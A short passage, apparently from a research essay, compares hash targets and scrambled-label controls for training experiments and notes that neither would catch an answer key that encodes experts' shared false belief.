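Hash targets and scrambled labels overlap very little, which is a reason to use both. A short program can generate a thousand hash targets in well under a second, but scrambling labels requires at least one more training run, and probably several, because Mao and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards varied greatly from run to run.

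None of the three would reveal a mistake in the answer key for the hard questions. If experts share a false belief and write it into the key, a model that learns the belief from easy questions will score well on the hard ones. Training on scrambled labels would remove the gain, which would make the easy examples with unscrambled labels look even more valuable. The cryptographic controls would show no problem because their answer keys are correct by construction.
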